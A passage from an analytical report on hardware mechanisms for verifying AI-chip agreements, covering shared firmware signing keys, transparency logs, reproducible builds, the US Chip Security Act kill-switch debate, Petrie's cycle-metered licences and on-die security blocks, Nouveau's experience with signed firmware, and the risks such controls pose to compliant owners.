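On chips without a second slot, NVIDIA could split the vendor key itself, keeping one share and giving the others to the parties. The boot ROM would check the same kind of signature as before. This works only if nobody has the original key. NVIDIA could destroy its copies in front of witnesses, but it could not prove that no copy remained in a backup or with a former employee. For a new slot, the signers can generate their shares together, so the whole key never exists anywhere.

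### Logs of signed firmware

A public log is a list of every firmware image that a manufacturer has signed, built so that nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. The log combines the images' digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest covers the entire list. To prove that an image is in a log of about a million entries, the log's operator supplies 20 digests, which total 640 bytes.

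Inspectors could request an attestation from each accelerator and look up the reported firmware in the log. If the log didn't include it, either the manufacturer had signed it in secret or someone else had the manufacturer's signing key. On an H100, the key that signs the report depends on the loaded firmware, which makes it harder to pass off a rogue image as an approved one.

The log would not stop the rogue image from running, and an owner who broke the agreement openly could also stop sending reports. The log would mainly help against covert cheating, because a secretly signed image becomes evidence against the manufacturer as soon as an inspector gets a copy.

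A log can prevent misuse if the device that checks signatures also requires proof of logging. Google's Chrome browser does this for websites by rejecting newly issued certificates that lack proof that public logs have accepted them. For an accelerator to do the same, its boot ROM would have to hold the log operator's public key, which would in effect make the operator another cosigner. Its advantage over an ordinary cosigner is that it could record every image without judging it, so a security fix would take effect almost at once. A rogue image would take effect just as quickly, but everyone could see it.

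### Knowing what one is signing

A cosigner who receives a finished firmware file cannot easily tell what it does. The manufacturer could let the signers read the source code, from which software called a compiler builds the file. They would then need proof that the file came from that source. In a reproducible build, the same source and the same tools always produce exactly the same file. Each signer builds the firmware on its own computers and signs only if

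H(own build) = H(manufacturer's file).

This check would have exposed the part of the XZ back door that was missing from the public source. It would also catch a manufacturer that showed its partners one program and shipped another. It cannot catch a weakness in the source itself, which a skilled insider could disguise as an ordinary programming error. It also relies on a trustworthy compiler, so the signers should build with tools from more than one origin if they can.

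Manufacturers will resist showing their source code to a foreign government. Petrie and Aarne cite proprietary designs as an obstacle to manufacturers' cooperation, and they expect firmware on a proprietary chip to be harder for auditors to verify than a dedicated, open processor. A small file containing only the module check would ease both problems, because the parties could publish it and keep the rest of the firmware confidential. They would still need to confirm that the remaining firmware could not bypass the check.

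Petrie recommends that auditors and researchers with no ties to the manufacturer review a licensing design, because the manufacturer may care more about cost and its customers' convenience. Rohlf is pessimistic about how much such reviews can achieve. He assumes that adversaries will find and exploit any flaw, and that fixing it will be hard when they hold the hardware.

### Back doors and kill switches

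On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20, a version of its Hopper chips made for the Chinese market, contained back doors (hidden ways into a device). The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

NVIDIA denied it, and the following week rejected the whole idea under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that such functions would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit.

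China may have reason to worry even if NVIDIA's denial is true. If a chip runs any firmware with NVIDIA's signature, NVIDIA could sign a version that shuts the chip down under certain conditions. The owner would have to install it, but owners regularly install updates without knowing everything in them. China cannot rule this out by testing chips, because NVIDIA could write the firmware after the tests.

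Requiring a Chinese signature as well would let a Chinese agency refuse any image it had not inspected, so an American order to NVIDIA could not put a shutdown function into chips in China. The second signature would also prevent a manufacturer from freeing its own country's chips from the module. It would not protect against a function hidden in the silicon. Finding one would require inspecting the design and sample chips.

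NVIDIA's objection applies more directly to the module. A device that can withhold the permission an accelerator needs to start is a kill switch, even if the parties have agreed to it and published how it works. An intruder who took over the modules could keep a data centre's accelerators from starting. Publishing the design and sharing control reduce that risk, but the owner would still be accepting a new way for its chips to fail.

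### What American law may require

Congress has been debating a related mechanism to curb smuggling. Within 180 days of becoming law, the House bill of May 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have required exported AI chips to verify their location using software, firmware or hardware. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and to mandate any additional mechanism it judged appropriate.

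The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the same study clause in the Senate's version would in effect make manufacturers install a kill switch. That goes further than the text, which orders a study, but the House bill let the department turn the results into a requirement, so the concern had some basis.

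A House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records. In June its sponsor proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, left out the study of modifying chips. His text would accept on-site inspections and company attestations as well as location signals. It states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.)

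Under the clause, the law does not order the department to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid the department or a manufacturer to introduce one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes similar wording as an explicit prohibition of kill switches, but the clause is weaker than that. Another clause in Huizenga's amendment preserves the department's other export-control powers. Both clauses would give a Chinese buyer limited reassurance.

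The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could implement the safeguards. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

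NVIDIA has since moved towards tracking chips with its own system. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which rent out computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the servers that reads data from the GPUs and sends it to an NVIDIA cloud service. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it also uses attestation to confirm that components are genuine. The program only reads data, so it can monitor chips but not stop them.

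By early December, the bill was close to passing. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the bill in the final defence package, and that it had changed little. Congress had not yet voted on the package, which has passed every year for half a century. China had objected in July, when the Senate was moving to include this bill and two others on chip exports (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

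Huizenga's amendment would do little to bring about a shared module. Its requirements apply to exported chips, and it does not direct the department to cover chips in the United States, which China would most want an agreement to cover. It also does not direct the department to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware, although its definition of security mechanisms includes hardware ones. If the department chose a firmware mechanism, it would depend on the manufacturer's signature.

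The commercial incentives have also shifted. Petrie hoped that manufacturers would accept licensing in return for permission to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. The June amendment allows for this by inviting the department to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms. But another bill in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. During that time, NVIDIA could not expect to gain Chinese customers for its best chips by adding a module. The United States would probably have to order NVIDIA to put a second key in its chips, and China would have to order Huawei to do the same.

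## What can the module still control once the chip is running?

Even if both governments ordered a second key, and every accelerator needed a fresh ticket from its module at every start, the parties would have no control over a chip that was already running. If they told the modules to stop signing tickets, every accelerator that was on would keep working until something restarted it.

How long a refusal by the module takes to stop the accelerators depends on when their owner restarts them. If a data centre restarts each accelerator about every 60 days, at random times, 61 per cent would still be running after 30 days and 22 per cent after 90. An owner who expected the refusal would postpone restarts and keep far more of them running.

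The parties also cannot tell from approval at boot what workload the chip will run. The ticket covers the firmware's digest, the chip's identity number, the nonce and a minimum version. The host computer sends programs and model weights later, and the same approved firmware will execute either a weather forecast or a training run that the agreement forbids.

### Restarts, expiry and allowances

The simplest way to extend the module's control past startup is to force the chip to restart. A timer on the die could reset it every week, and the boot ROM would then require a new ticket. The timer must be inaccessible to all firmware. It must also trigger a full restart, because some designs, including Caliptra, do not reload their firmware after a warm reset. A module that controls the board's reset line could also force restarts, but the owner could cut that wire.

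Restarting an accelerator clears its memory, so the owner has to save a training run beforehand and reload it afterwards. If each restart took ten minutes, weekly restarts would use 0.1 per cent of the chip's time and daily restarts 0.7 per cent. Petrie and Aarne guess that extra costs of 1 to 2 per cent would typically be a significant burden on developers, or 5 per cent if regulations required the measure.

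An expiring permission avoids the interruption. A new field in the ticket sets how long the permission lasts, and the chip stops only if that time runs out before a renewal arrives. A duration is easier to enforce than a calendar date because the chip only has to measure elapsed time. The period should begin when the chip generates the nonce. If it began when the ticket arrived, an owner could request a renewal early, hold back the signed reply until the current permission was about to end, and then run the chip for an extra period after the module had stopped signing.

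A metered allowance limits use instead of time. The chip receives permission to do a set amount of work, counts it down and stops at zero. Petrie's 2024 licensing design is the most detailed version for existing chips.

### Petrie's licence

A licence in this design is a small file, signed by the regulator, with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity number of the chip it is for, and a licence number. After secure boot, the chip's firmware does the following:

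1. It looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence. The licence must name this chip, carry a higher number than any licence the chip has used, grant a reasonable allowance (not a negative one, for example) and have a valid signature from the regulator.
2. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for more licences and refuses to complete any computation.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
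4. While the chip works, it subtracts the cycles from the meter. At zero it halts the chip and returns to step 1.

Petrie counts clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use, which is simple to regulate, and because every AI chip can count them. He does not try to distinguish between kinds of work.

His example licence allows 10^15 cycles. NVIDIA gives the H100 PCIe card a boost clock, its highest rated speed, of 1,755 MHz, or 1.755 × 10^9 cycles a second. The licence would therefore last

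10^15 ÷ (1.755 × 10^9) ≈ 570,000 seconds,

which is about 6.6 days. At the card's base clock of 1,125 MHz it would last about 10.3 days. An owner who slows the chip down gains time but no extra cycles.

At boost speed, a chip would use about 277 such licences in five years. If it recorded each one by burning a fuse and had 100 spare fuses, the fuses would run out after 660 days. Petrie proposes putting more cycles in each licence. To make 100 fuses last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, so the parties would wait up to 18 days for a refusal to take effect. Restarts use up fuses faster, because the chip loses the rest of a partly used licence when the power goes off.

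Owners could also save licences for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. Ten unused licences would keep an H100 running for 66 days. Petrie suggests that regulators require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

Where a chip has no secure memory for licence numbers, the proposed fallback is the random request described earlier, which the regulator must sign each time. Each signature lets the chip run a set number of operations before it must send another request. This also prevents stockpiling, since nobody can sign a request that the chip has not yet made, but it makes the chip dependent on a prompt reply.

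Boot-time protection does not cover what happens next. Petrie lists three targets for an owner whose chip has started normally:

- The meter. Someone who tampers with signal wires might make it under-count. The chip could compare several clocks and throw away the remaining allowance if they disagreed.
- The comparison between the meter and the allowance. An owner might find a way of using the chip that avoids it. Petrie would tie the comparison to an operation that the chip has to perform often.
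- The halt. He says only that the defence depends on how the manufacturer builds it.

### The module in the regulator's place

A module attached to the accelerator could issue the licences. The chip would send it a nonce and its identity number, as at boot, and the module would return a signed allowance. Because the reply comes at once, each licence could be short. An allowance of about 6.3 × 10^12 cycles would last an hour at boost speed, so a refusal would stop the chip within an hour instead of a week. Each new allowance should replace the old one, because if the chip added them together, the owner could request licences all day and accumulate months of permission.

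But the module also sits in the owner's building, and it will go on renewing unless it receives a stop order. The owner controls the network, so the parties cannot count on that order getting through. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, similarly notes that no signal reliably reaches a shielded chip with no internet connection. It therefore uses a dead man's switch, which turns the chip off unless it keeps receiving approval.

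The module therefore needs an expiring mandate of its own. If the parties signed one every 30 days, the chips would halt at most 30 days and an hour after a refusal. The mandate could also be a number of cycles. Eight H100s running at boost speed for 30 days use about 3.6 × 10^16 cycles, and the module could subtract each licence's cycles from that total. It would need a counter that nobody can reverse. Designers can build one into a new device, but Petrie could not tell how much secure memory the H100 has left.

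Renewal also gives the parties some influence over the workload. Petrie and Aarne suggest issuing new licences only if evidence collected by verification software shows that recent use of the accelerators kept to the rules. Because this checks only past use, an owner with a 30-day mandate could spend up to a month on a forbidden training run before a refusal to renew took effect, and would keep whatever the run had produced.

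The module controls only the supply of licences. The meter and the halt still run on the accelerator, in firmware that the manufacturer signs, so the earlier points about older releases and the vendor key apply to them. A flaw that let the owner take over the processor that keeps the meter would also remove the limit without any new signature. The limit would stay disabled until the next restart, which the owner can delay.

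The choice of processor therefore matters. On an H100, GSP-RM takes commands from the driver throughout the day, which gives an owner many chances to find such a flaw. The FSP communicates much less with the driver, but NVIDIA has not said publicly whether the FSP can count cycles or stop the arithmetic units.

### Thousands of locks on one die

Petrie's later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moves the meter and the halt from firmware into thousands of "security blocks" on each accelerator. These are small circuits that each do a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block separately generates a nonce, checks a licence and keeps an allowance. The allowance is zero at power-on and falls by one with each operation, and the block works only while its allowance is above zero. If enough blocks stop, the chip's results are useless.

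| | Firmware licence (2024) | Security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's public key | In firmware that the manufacturer signs | Wired into the circuit |
| Meter | In firmware, perhaps with cross-checks | One in each block |
| At zero | Firmware halts the chip | Each block stops its own part of the work |
| Ways to remove the limit | New signed firmware, or one successful attack on the meter or halt | A flaw in the design, or physical changes to most of the blocks |
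| Chips it can cover | Some already sold, perhaps within a year | New designs only |

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 400 million, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip need little protection, because each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted.

Petrie would also mix several designs on one chip, so that a single discovery could not unlock all the blocks. Some blocks would use algorithms that quantum computers should not be able to break, and others would use no cryptography. A block without cryptography shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must reveal the 50 bits that the nonce selects. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper knows at most half the secret and still has to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. That takes around 2^25 attempts,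 or about a year if the block allows one a second.

An external module on the board would suit this arrangement because the nonces would never leave the building. The blocks on one chip send out roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces for each renewal, and Petrie expects owners of isolated data centres to worry that secret data could leave the same way.

The proposal exists only on paper so far. It is mainly meant to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. It treats a state that openly unlocks its own chips as a more ambitious case, although such a state would worry treaty partners most. The proposal relies on a chip layout in which every useful path passes through several blocks. Petrie proposes that auditors check this by examining the layout and taking sample chips apart, which the manufacturer would have to allow.

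### What a chip can do without approved firmware

The halt may be less complete than these designs assume. A chip without all of its firmware may still do part of its work, depending on which piece is missing. On some NVIDIA graphics cards, for example, developers of the open-source driver Nouveau lost access to some functions when NVIDIA began to require signed firmware.

Two pieces of firmware mattered most to the open driver, according to *Status Report* (Herbst, Pitoiset and colleagues, 2016). One switches the GPU between tasks, and without it the driver could not use the card to speed up graphics or video at all. The other manages power, and without it the driver could not control the fans or raise the clock speed efficiently. NVIDIA launched its second-generation Maxwell cards in September 2014 but did not release the signed task-switching firmware for them until February 2016, so the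 open driver had no acceleration on these cards for 17 months. NVIDIA did not go on to release the power-management firmware.

The cards then worked, but only at the low clock speeds they had at start-up. Larabel compared the open driver with NVIDIA's own in *Nouveau GTX 900 Linux 4.6 Testing*. On the GeForce GTX 980 Ti, the open driver drew 13.4 frames a second in one graphics test, against 108.4 with NVIDIA's driver, and 64.8 against 385.2 in another. These rates are 12 and 17 per cent of the card's normal performance. The low clocks probably do not account for the whole gap, because the open driver's software was also less polished.

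Nouveau's developers could even set the highest clock speeds on the older Kepler cards, which need no signed firmware, as Phoronix's *The NVIDIA vs. Open-Source Nouveau Linux Driver Benchmarks For Summer 2018* (2018) noted. Those cards were still the open driver's best-supported discrete NVIDIA graphics cards.

The restriction has lasted for the whole life of the affected cards. Ekstrand (2025), in *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, announced a new open-source graphics driver for three generations of cards and described most of them as "stuck forever at boot clocks". Nouveau's current status page, *Accelerated Open Source driver for NVIDIA GPUs*, offers "little hope" of faster clocks for the second-generation Maxwell cards, Pascal or Volta. For about twelve years, therefore, volunteers with no laboratory have failed to get round a signature check.

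Nouveau can change clock speeds on cards from Turing onwards because NVIDIA supplied firmware for the GSP, which adjusts the clocks. Nouveau's power-management page dates the driver's support for this to Linux 6.7. Henning (2025), in *drm/nouveau*, proposed making the GSP firmware the default for Turing and Ampere cards, but the driver would still fall back to an older set of firmware if it could not find the GSP's, and users could still choose the older set. A module scheme would have to block both routes to the older firmware.

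A limit only in GSP-RM would not restrict an Ampere chip that can start without it. The chip would probably stay at its low boot clocks. The parties would have to check whether the A100 behaves like the graphics cards. On the Ada generation and later, Nouveau has always needed the GSP firmware.

The parties to an agreement should withhold the firmware that accelerators need to compute at all, not only the firmware that makes them fast. If 50,000 accelerators fell to 12 per cent of their normal speed, they could still do the work of about 6,000. Graphics tests are a rough guide to AI workloads, but that much computing power might be enough for a forbidden project.

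### What an honest owner risks

Any mechanism that can stop a cheat can also stop an owner who has kept to the agreement, for example when a module breaks. If 1 per cent of modules failed each year, a data centre with 50,000 accelerators and a module on each would lose the use of 500 chips a year until technicians replaced the modules. That is a tiny share of its capacity, but a training run that used 10,000 accelerators together would have a module fail about every four days. Petrie and Aarne want such hardware either to allow regular maintenance or to tolerate partial failures.

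A fault in the modules' shared code would be far worse. Suppose the code counted milliseconds in a 32-bit number, which overflows after 49.7 days. Modules switched on the same morning would then all fail seven weeks later. At an assumed $2 an hour for each accelerator, stopping 50,000 accelerators for a day would cost $2.4 million.

Each approver can also withhold its approval of a renewal. A government could refuse to renew a mandate during a trade dispute that has nothing to do with AI. An intruder could destroy the signing keys, and chips with the matching public key wired into their circuits would never work again. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted copies of the keys in several countries or regions, but each copy could also be stolen. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft.

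#### Spare modules

A second module on the board lets the accelerator keep running when one fails. However, the owner then needs to defeat only one of the two, and two modules with separate mandates could grant twice the allowance. Modules with identical code would also fail together. Two independent designs would avoid this, but a flaw in either would free the chip from control. A spare kept in a storeroom should have no authority until the parties certify it for a particular accelerator, because otherwise it could serve a chip they do not know about.

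#### Grace periods

The chip could keep running for some days after a missed renewal. Petrie similarly proposes licences that last for days, so that if the network connection breaks, people have time to restore contact by satellite or carry the data by hand. With a week's grace, technicians could replace a module without stopping the training run. But an owner who broke the agreement would also get that week, which would allow 8.4 million accelerator-hours of computing on 50,000 accelerators, and could use it to start altering the chips.

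Any grace period has to end when the chip loses power. A chip that has just started can't prove that it recently had permission to run, so a one-week grace period at start-up would let the owner restart it every week and never use the module. The designers could allow a few emergency starts, each of which burns a fuse. With ten fuses and three days per start, the owner could run the chip without the module for at most 30 days in total.

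A gentler alternative is for an accelerator without a renewal to drop to its boot clocks instead of halting. Its memory would keep the training run intact until a new module arrived. The parties would give up roughly the share of computing that the Nouveau tests suggest, for as long as the owner chose to continue.

#### Several approvers

If any two of three approvers can renew a mandate, no single government can shut down the other's data centres by refusing. But the risk of missing a renewal accumulates over time. The previous section assumed that each signer had a 10 per cent chance of being slow or unwilling. If the same held each month, a sole approver would have a 72 per cent chance of missing at least one renewal in a year, and a two-of-three group would have a 29 per cent chance. A grace period would cover most cases in which signers were slow rather than unwilling.

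The rule weakens each party's power to stop the chips to the same degree. If the three approvers were an American agency, a Chinese agency and a joint technical body, China would need the technical body's agreement to stop American accelerators. Otherwise, the other two could keep renewing indefinitely, even if China had found evidence of cheating.
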